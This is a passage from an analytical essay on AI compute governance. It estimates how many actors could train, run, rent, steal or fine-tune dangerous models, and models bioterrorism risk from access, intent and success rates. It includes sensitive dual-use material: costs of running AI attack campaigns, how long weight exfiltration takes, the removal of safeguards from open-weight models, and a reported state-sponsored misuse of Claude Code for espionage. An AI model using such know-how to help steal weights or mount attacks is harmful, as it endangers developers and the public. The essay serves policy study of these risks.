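| Assumption | Range tried | Count after two years | Largest count divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of algorithmic progress | 3-fold to 60-fold a year | 180 to 72,000 | 400 |
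| Starting threshold | 5 × 10²⁷ down to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 200 to 20,000 | 100 |
| Efficiency of the newcomers | 61 times worse than the leaders, or equal | 33 to 2,000 | 61 |
| Distribution of budgets | Equal bands, or 1/B | 60 to 2,000 | 33 |
| Compute for experiments | Stops growing, or keeps growing | 270 to 2,000 | 7 |
| Actors at the start | 10 to 30 | 1,000 to 3,000 | 3 |
| Spending by each actor | Constant, or growing by half each year | 2,000 to 4,500 | 2.3 |
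| Hardware price-performance | Constant, or improving 1.4-fold a year | 2,000 to 3,900 | 2 |
| Rate for actors below 10²⁵ FLOP | 3-fold or 10-fold a year | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 |

The rate of algorithmic progress ranks first in the table only because the table starts from the 1/B distribution. With equal bands, raising *g* from 3 to 60 increases the count only from 39 to 91, so the distribution determines whether the rate matters much. Researchers have published many estimates of *g* but very little on how many actors have each budget, so a survey of budgets might improve the estimate more than another study of algorithms.

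The order also depends on the date. After three years, the range for the rate widens from 400-fold to 8,000-fold, and slower progress below 10²⁵ FLOP reduces the count 20-fold instead of twofold. An error in the starting threshold changes the count by the same factor at any date.

### The limit of 16 chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total speed, without monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task over a network, or are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits a second in total, which is faster than a home internet connection.

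At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 16 H100s do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. The running example needs 2,500 times as much, so these chips could start a year-long training run for it after 7.1 years at *g* = 3, 3.4 years at *g* = 10 and 1.9 years at *g* = 60. The model would be ready a year later. Scher and colleagues' more optimistic assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation give 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. This shortens the waits to 6.3, 3.0 and 1.7 years, so the exact speed of the chips makes little difference.

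Someone who secretly combined ten such clusters could start 2.1 years earlier at the slowest rate and about seven months earlier at the fastest. This would break the treaty, but inspectors might not notice. Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. He acknowledges that a competent adversary might be able to hide the transfers.

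Lowering the chip limit would solve the problem only for a while. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to a single chip within two and a half years. At tenfold a year this would take 14 months, and at sixtyfold about eight. After that, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

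They therefore want to restrict research as well as training. Another reason they give is that progress can come in sudden jumps, which give inspectors little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of progress at threefold a year. Researchers might also develop a different kind of AI that needs far less compute, in which case a limit on chips might not help at all.

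The restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods for training across scattered computers. They would also cover better AI chips and better ways to make them, so the treaty is meant to slow *h* as well as *g*. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Each country would set up an agency to enforce the rules, and international officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

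If the restrictions cut algorithmic progress to 1.3-fold a year and chips stopped improving, the running example would stay out of reach of 16 H100s for about 30 years. The 1.3 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how well such restrictions would work.

### When compute limits stop working

Barnett asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, even if they later wanted to. He distinguishes two ways algorithmic progress weakens a compute limit. A dangerous model may come to need less compute than the legal threshold, in which case governments have to lower the threshold. Or people may become able to train the model on clusters too small to monitor, in which case lowering the threshold doesn't help because nobody can check compliance.

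He thinks compute limits would probably become infeasible eventually if progress continued, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He doesn't estimate when that might happen. If such a card is a fifth as fast as an H100 and has enough memory, it would take about 11 years of threefold annual progress before one card could train the model in the running example in a year. At tenfold progress it would take 5.3 years, and at sixtyfold 3.0. Faster cards would shorten all three times.

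Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas some other problems, such as a failure of chip-monitoring technology, can be fixed later. He also sees no clear point of no return, because nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do or how many untracked chips are too many. He concludes that governments should act early. For now he recommends fairly cheap steps, such as tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and encouraging small buyers to rent chips instead of owning them.

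His broader point about efficiency is widely accepted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Many people who accept his point would still oppose restrictions on research.

The most practical objection is that governments couldn't enforce them. Barnett acknowledges that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. He expects enforcement to be easier because few people can advance the frontier, and a government might struggle to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing. This advantage would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

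The restrictions might also have to cover training data. If most recent progress comes from better data, as Beren Millidge believes, banning new algorithms would leave the main cause of progress in place. Scher and colleagues include data curation and generation in their definition of frontier methods. But many more people know how to filter text or write good examples than how to design a new kind of network, so inspectors would have far more people to watch.

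Free speech is another difficulty, at least in the United States. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person comes up with it. Nobody has settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The case for secrecy is weaker for AI research in one respect, because companies and universities already share much of the relevant knowledge.

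Critics also fear that a government with the power to monitor researchers and computers would abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept that it could, but argue that the alternative is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their argument depends on the belief that superintelligence is near, so it is much less persuasive to someone who worries only about the misuse of weaker models, and who might prefer better defences against biological attacks to restrictions on research.

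Someone who accepts the danger might still want to wait for clearer evidence before restricting research. How much the wait matters depends on *g*. If the running example comes within reach of someone with 16 H100s after 7.1 years, a government that waits a year before acting has about six years left. If it takes 1.9 years, the same delay uses up more than half the time.

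## Counting actors who do not need to train a model

An actor with 16 H100s may have to wait two to seven years before it can start training the model in the running example, but eight H100s are enough to run an existing model with a trillion parameters. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model and other people can download, copy or rent it, inference compute limits who can use it, and a count based on training compute leaves out nearly all of them.

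Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that regulating AI through compute assumes a "Big Compute" paradigm, in which powerful models are closed and need large clusters that governments can find. Small, hidden and open-weight models don't fit that assumption. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few.

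### The hardware for running a large model

Chips run a model fastest when their memory holds all its parameters. Storing each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, usually reduces the model's quality somewhat, but it shrinks a trillion parameters to about 500 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so one server with eight of them has 640 GB, enough to hold all the parameters.

The chips also need room for a cache, which holds intermediate results for the text the model is working on. Epoch AI uses a simple formula to work out which models fit on a gaming chip:

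memory needed = weights + cache + overhead

Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter for the weights (4-bit models take slightly more than half a byte in practice), about 7 GB of cache for 8,000 tokens of text, and about 2 GB of overhead. On the eight-chip server, the weights would take 540 GB, and the overhead about 17 GB if each chip needs its own. The remaining 83 GB could hold about a dozen conversations of 8,000 tokens, or about five of 20,000 tokens. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Epoch AI chose its cache figure for much smaller models.

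At $2.95 per H100-hour, the server costs $23.60 an hour. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. At the rates assumed earlier, that run would cost about $12 million, enough to rent the server for 57 years. The $1.02 billion for the running example would pay for almost 5,000 years of rental.

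| Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Sufficient hardware | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 22 GB | One RTX 5090 gaming chip | Under $2,500 to buy |
| 1 trillion | 540 GB | 8 H100s | $24 an hour |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.5 TB | 24 H100s | $71 an hour |

The last row describes a model the size of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot has released, according to TechInformed. Kimi K3 is slightly too big for the 1.28 TB of memory on the 16 H100s that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. But the treaty's limit is on computing speed, and 16 H200s are equally fast and have about 2.3 TB. The limit would therefore stop people from training large models but still let them run the largest open ones.

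Neither price nor supply keeps this count small. Someone with $7,000 could rent the eight-chip server for 12 days. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five largest held chips with the combined computing power of about 725,000 such servers.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Almost anyone can run an open-weight model, so the count depends on the capability lag, which is how long a capability takes to appear in an open-weight model after it first appears in a closed one. Epoch AI measured this lag for January to May 2026 with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months.

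The test for "significantly better" is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If its score has to be higher outright, the lag is six months. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has widened slightly.

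The gap between open-weight models and the frontier seems to have narrowed on cyberattacks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025.

AISI tested the models in two ways. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network described earlier, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the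 frontier, so V4-Pro's lag on this test is longer than the headline range. AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has only a few of them.

Later measurements are mostly in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were also about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

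In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report a faster trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time has halved with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in six. But three eras are very few data points, and the result depends on which models and benchmarks represent each era, a choice that Cloutier and colleagues call subjective. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag grew from three months to four over part of the same period.

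The running example shows how such a lag affects the count. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147.4 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months later, scores 148.2, a difference well within the margins of error, and Moonshot trained it with about a ninetieth of the compute. If Grok 4's general ability had been enough to help cause a catastrophe, which nobody has shown, then anyone able to rent a server would have had that ability by the end of January 2026. Someone who had to train such a model for $20,000 would have waited between 2.6 and 9.8 years.

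### Models that run on a gaming chip

Some people don't need to rent a server. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI also compared the best models that fit on a single gaming chip with the best models of any kind. It fitted a straight line to each group's top scores and calculated the average gap between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
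| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The first three measures overlap because the index includes the two tests below it. Epoch AI summarises the lag as 6 to 12 months, but warns that it may be somewhat longer in practice because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. However, small models were catching up with the frontier on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with the frontier's 80.

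Someone who owns a gaming chip doesn't have to pass a cloud provider's checks, and nobody else sees what they run. If a model that fits on one gaming chip could help cause a catastrophe, millions of actors would have enough compute to misuse it.

Longer tasks take up more memory, which leaves room only for a smaller model. An RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters with room for only 8,000 tokens of text, but reasoning models could already average 20,000 tokens per answer when Epoch AI did the study. With a cache for 20,000 tokens, the limit falls to about 25 billion parameters. Part of a bigger model can be kept in the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly. For cyberattacks that take an AI agent thousands of steps, the estimated lag of 6 to 12 months is probably too short.

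### Why the practical lag may be longer

Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch AI thinks this may be because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Similarly, Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it.

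Measuring the lag from a closed model's release also makes it look shorter, because the developer had the model before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable. Adding 114 days to Epoch AI's four-month lag would nearly double it.

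A model can also score well in general but be weak at the particular skill an attacker needs. Semgrep, a software security company, found that GLM-5.2 slightly outperformed Claude at detecting a common type of flaw, for about $0.17 per flaw found. But Semgrep's co-founder said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working attack. A few weeks later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported on a stronger open model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was significantly worse than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, including writing such attacks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels of the test, on which the leading American models averaged about 76%.

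Some errors instead understate what open models can do. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The largest differences in Semgrep's results came from the software around a model, which pointed it at the right parts of a program, and a skilled attacker could write such software for an open model.

For most capabilities, a lag of four months to a year seems reasonable. Nobody has published a comparable lag for biological weapons, and AISI says its cyber results don't carry over to other fields.

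### Distillation and fine-tuning

An actor can also fine-tune a model it has downloaded, often very cheaply. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made s1-32B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a thousand worked examples. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B scores 47% on GPQA Diamond, and s1-32B scores about 60%. The fine-tuning took about seven H100-hours, which would cost around $20 today.

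The examples came from one of Google's Gemini models, so this was also distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation can cost more than ordinary fine-tuning, but most of the extra cost is for the outputs. Suppose a developer collects 13 million exchanges, the number Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting from Claude, with 1,000 tokens in each. At $20 per million tokens, the exchanges would cost $260,000. Training on all that text would take 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $5,000 of chip time, for a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token.

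Memory is a bigger obstacle than chip time. Fine-tuning every parameter with the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need at least 200 H100s, though for only nine hours in this example. Methods that use less memory keep the original parameters fixed and train a small set of extra ones, which takes little more hardware than running the model. Compute therefore prevents hardly anyone from fine-tuning, and the main requirements are suitable training examples and some skill.

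Distillation also passes on only what the stronger model outputs. If its developer blocks requests for working cyberattacks, distillers get no examples of them to train on. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much worse than the leading American models at writing working cyberattacks.

### Theft

Thieves don't have to wait for a model to be released openly. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around 1 TB. If a closed model is about as large, copying it over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. A developer can slow the theft by limiting how much data leaves its network. With a limit of 10 GB a day, it would take 100 days, giving the security team more time to notice.

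A developer has many copies to protect, because training spreads the weights over many chips and saves them frequently. Barnett also points out that a developer could extract weights from its own secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could, so insiders matter. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and any who have access to the weights could steal a copy, alone or for somebody else.

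Nobody has counted the actors who could do this, so the following is a judgement:

- Major states very probably could, since their intelligence services can combine hacking with recruiting staff. Most of them could also afford to train a dangerous model, so they add little to the total.
- Some smaller states have skilled hackers but few AI chips. They are the main addition to the count, at perhaps ten or twenty actors.
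- Rival companies could hire or bribe an employee, though most would have a great deal to lose.
- Criminal groups might succeed against a developer or cloud company with weak security, but probably not against the best-protected ones.
- A lone outsider is unlikely to succeed, while a lone insider might.

Theft of model weights would therefore directly add few actors to the count, perhaps a few dozen. The bigger danger is that a thief publishes the weights or passes them on. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the spread while only a small group has the weights, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

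### Renting a model

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The group did not need to train a model or own AI chips, so counting chip owners or large training runs would have missed it. Developers can report only the misuse they detect, so their reports give a minimum for the number of such actors.

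Anyone with an account could in principle do the same unless the developer's safeguards stopped them. Safeguards may stop most novices, but a well-organised group that loses one account can try to open another, so safeguards don't remove a fixed number of actors from the count. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe safeguards as reducing attackers' effective access.

An open-weight model offers much less protection, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't monitor what they do.

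Restricted release has a clearer effect on the number of actors. In 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 for customers in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Only the developer, approved customers, and anyone who breaks into their systems or steals the weights could then use such a model.

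Such restrictions work only until someone offers a similar model without them. SC Media reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. If one of those companies releases the weights, the number of actors with that capability rises almost immediately from perhaps a few hundred to millions.

As long as every capable developer keeps its weights private and secure, the number of actors who can train the model is a good guide to the number who can use it without anyone's permission. But if even one of the 10 to 30 actors able to train it publishes the weights, others can use the model without training it. The date of the first release then matters far more than whether the number of actors able to train the model grows threefold or tenfold a year.

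### When inference compute still limits an attacker

AISI published the cost of running its simulated network attack with a limit of 100 million tokens. The last two columns extrapolate from that cost to an individual's budget and to a very large campaign.

| Model | One run | Runs for $7,000 | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 82 | $8.5 million |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 152 | $4.6 million |
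| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 5,900 | $119,000 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker with its own server would have different costs. Those costs can be roughly estimated for a trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Each token takes about two operations per parameter used, so 100 million tokens take 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10% utilisation, the eight-chip server would need 2.2 hours, which costs about $52. Utilisation could easily be lower, and the cost higher, for someone running only a few conversations at once.

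V4-Pro was the cheapest model, but it may not be the best value because it got less far into the network than the others. On tasks that V4-Pro and the closed model Opus 4.5 both solved every time, AISI paid an average of $0.28 per task for V4-Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

At these prices, compute doesn't limit someone who wants a few hundred answers about making a pathogen, or who attacks a single company, but it does limit attacks on very many targets. A campaign of 100,000 runs with Opus would cost $8.5 million, which is more than most criminal groups could spend. If the price of a given capability keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, the rate given in *The Price of Progress*, the same campaign would cost between $85,000 and $340,000 after two years.

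Prices may not fall that fast if chips remain scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. An attacker who needs a lot of inference compute has to outbid legitimate customers for it.

Attacking quickly is also expensive, because it requires running many agents at once. If one eight-chip server can run about ten agents, an attacker who wants to run 10,000 at once needs 8,000 H100s. Renting them for 100 days would cost $57 million, the same as a training run of nearly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At most hundreds of actors could afford that, so the earlier counts for large training runs roughly apply to attacks on this scale, even when the attacker gets the model for free.

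### Whether developers should release weights

AISI lists several real benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on it not to change or disappear, and some kinds of safety research require access to the weights. Open weights help many defenders as well as attackers. A small company that can't get into a restricted programme can still use GLM-5.2 to look for flaws in its own software at $0.17 each.

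A release also adds very few actors if a comparable open model already exists. On Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo was almost three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so withholding Ergo would have kept few capabilities from anyone. This argument is weaker for the leading open model, because its developer decides when everyone else gets its capabilities and can't reverse that decision. Restrictive licences do little to prevent misuse. TechInformed notes that Kimi K3's licence puts conditions on some businesses but not on internal use, and an attacker would presumably ignore it anyway.

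If one developer holds back a model, this may only delay its capabilities becoming public until another developer publishes a similar model. The delay can still be valuable, although supporters of open models see no reason to hold back if it is only temporary. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get an equivalent model without safeguards.

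*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in October 2026, as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert's best guess is that many more people are now trying to fix such flaws, and he takes reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system is working. The disclosures alone don't show whether the flaws were found with open or closed models, so they are weak evidence about the effect of releasing model weights.

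The value of a few months' delay depends on the harm. A software company can fix a flaw within days or weeks of learning about it, so four to seven months is a useful head start. Developing a vaccine and stockpiling protective equipment usually take much longer. If an open-weight model could give a novice decisive help with a biological weapon, the number of capable actors would jump long before those defences were ready. The case against being the first to release such a model is therefore much stronger than for one that helps with cyberattacks.

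## From actors who could to actors who would succeed

If a developer releases a model that can help cause a catastrophe, the number of actors with access may jump from a few dozen to millions. Attacks won't necessarily increase as much, because most people don't want to kill anyone and many of those who try will fail. For a group of similar actors,

expected successful attacks per year = A × I × S

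where A is the number of actors with access, I is the share of them who try in a given year, and S is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Early and late arrivals usually differ in both intent and skill, so an estimator has to calculate each group separately and add the results.

Suppose the number of actors with enough compute rises a thousandfold, from 20 to 20,000. The first 20 are states and large companies, and the newcomers are mostly small firms and groups. The rates in the table are invented.

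| Group | Actors with access | Share who try each year | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First actors | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.01 |
| Newcomers | 19,980 | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.004 |

The first group alone would succeed about once a century. With the newcomers added, the two groups together would succeed once every 71 years, so a thousandfold rise in access adds only 40% to the risk. If the newcomers were as willing as the first group but had only the skill given in the table, there would be about two successful attacks every five years. If they matched the first group in both willingness and skill, there would be ten a year.

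### An estimate for biological attacks

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates these terms for one kind of attack, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He imagines future AI systems that enable an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also help them plan an attack. The number of people able to make such a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

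The next table shows why the two increases differ. Its totals are products of Righetti's central inputs, so they don't exactly match his headline figures, which come from a simulation.

| Group | Able now | Able with AI | Yearly attempts per million able people, now and with AI | Share of the risk, now and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a doctorate in laboratory biology | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.3, 0.3 | 70%, 18% |
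| People with a science or engineering degree | 66,000 | 726,000 | 0.03, 0.06 | 23%, 63% |
| Others | 66,000 | 660,000 | 0.01, 0.02 | 8%, 19% |

Righetti assumes that biologists are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as other science graduates, so biologists pose most of the risk today in Righetti's estimate. They also know more about what is possible and have a better chance of succeeding. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was an anthrax researcher. AI only doubles the number of biologists who could carry out an attack, and most of the other people who gain that ability belong to groups that rarely try.

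But intent depends partly on the expected chance of success. Someone who expects to succeed within three months is more likely to start than someone who expects to spend a year and probably fail. This is presumably why Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for the two less skilled groups when AI helps them.

Success also depends on persistence. Righetti estimates that only about 8% of people willing to spend a month on such a project would continue for a year. In a survey of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), those who would persist for at least a year accounted for 63% of the expected successes among science graduates. AI would therefore make a large difference only if it helped people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

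All of this is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI systems and 0.15% to 13% with them. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, 0.1% without the systems and 0.6% with them, but his model, which they were reviewing, may have influenced them.

Intent is the hardest term to estimate. Past cases involving weapons of mass destruction suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggests 0.1 per million people. Survey answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, but Righetti suspects some respondents misunderstood the question.

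### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the few actors with great resources pose more biological risk than the far more numerous actors with few resources. Their model treats an attack as a chain of independent steps, all of which must succeed. An actor's chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, rising steeply from near zero for weak actors to near certainty for strong ones.

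According to *Who Should We Fear More*, if an attack happened, a strong actor would probably be responsible. With fewer steps, however, weak actors quickly become the likelier source. A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose ten strong actors each have a 90% chance of passing any step, and 10,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance. If everyone tried once, the expected numbers of successes would be:

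| Steps in the chain | Successes by strong actors | Successes by weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 24 |

If AI made two of eight steps certain to succeed for everyone, only six steps could still fail. Strong actors would succeed about a quarter more often, and weak actors would succeed eleven times as often.

Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step limits actors most. If weak actors each had a one-in-a-million chance of completing some step, the expected number of successes among 10,000 of them would be at most 0.01, however much AI helped with the other steps.

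Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, believes there is such a step. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who set out to do harm could develop a new biological agent with global consequences, and that neither AI nor better biotechnology removes the main obstacle. He therefore favours using intelligence services to find the large research programmes such a project needs over restricting what everyone else can do. He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he reads as saying that weak actors pose most of the danger. In their model, weak actors do so only when the chain is short.

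Montague's conclusion is about new agents, whereas Righetti's estimate is about known viruses. Montague thinks governments could probably contain even smallpox, because vaccines exist and much is already known about it. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if a lone attacker's virus starts an epidemic. So even if Montague is right about new agents, weak actors could still cause a catastrophe with a known virus unless governments contained it quickly.

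*Who Should We Fear More* gives some reason to study states and organised groups at least as closely as individuals. Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since made a similar point. In a passage quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they warn that AI companies focus too heavily on the lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states and terrorist groups.

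### Will somebody always want to?

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers what might happen if technology let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing crime and agreeing on global rules. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a summary of the paper, lists "easy nukes" as the first type of danger, meaning a technology so destructive and easy to use that a few people could do the damage. Bostrom calls those people the "apocalyptic residual". In a passage quoted in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he argues that people differ so much that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of them would choose it.

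If a share *p* of actors wants mass destruction, the chance that at least one of A actors does is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>A</sup>

With *p* at one in a million, the chance is 0.002% for 20 actors, 2% for 20,000, and close to certainty for 20 million.

Righetti's much lower rates lead to a similar result when access is wide enough. They imply roughly one attempt a century among the people he thinks could make a virus today, but two or three a year if all 220 million people in his model could do it. Rare intent is therefore much less reassuring when a model is available to everyone than when twenty companies have it.

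The usual reply is that such attacks have been very rare. Righetti reports no case in which terrorists successfully used a contagious pathogen. Even obtaining a biological agent is difficult, and in one database only 10 of 48 recorded attempts by individuals succeeded. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates that a biological or chemical terrorist attack becomes about a third as likely with each tenfold increase in deaths, so an attack with 1,000 deaths would be about 30 times less likely than one with a single death.

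One explanation for this rarity is that hardly anybody wants to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which they can get more easily with a bomb, and an epidemic could kill their own supporters. COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or ISIS more interested in biological weapons.

The other explanation is that people who wanted to do it lacked the means. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this view and argues that many people and groups would be motivated if the technology were widely available. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, fits this explanation because it failed several times to make biological weapons before it turned to the nerve gas sarin.

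The historical record can't easily separate the two explanations, because we can infer only that I × S is small from the low number of successful attacks. If attempts already succeed half the time, better help from AI can at most double the number of successful attacks for the same number of attempts. If they succeed 1% of the time, raising the rate to 50% multiplies successful attacks by 50, and more people may try once they expect to succeed.

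The record of attempts is also incomplete. About eight cases involving the poison ricin have become public in the US this century, but some experts told Righetti they believe more than ten people a year actually have such intentions. History is therefore good evidence that the risk has been low so far, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if success became easy.

### Knowledge and laboratory work

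Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that it's hard to identify what prevents biological attacks, and even harder to know whether AI is removing those barriers. A few experiments have tested parts of the question.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus.

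Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, since a rough 95% interval calculated from these counts runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti's scenario assumes a 10-point improvement, so models of that generation probably helped less than he assumes, although his scenario involves different people and a harder project.

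Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The interval is wide because few people completed the harder tasks, and because the estimate extends to similar tasks outside the trial. Under their statistical model, there is still an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

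The trial was too small for such low completion rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

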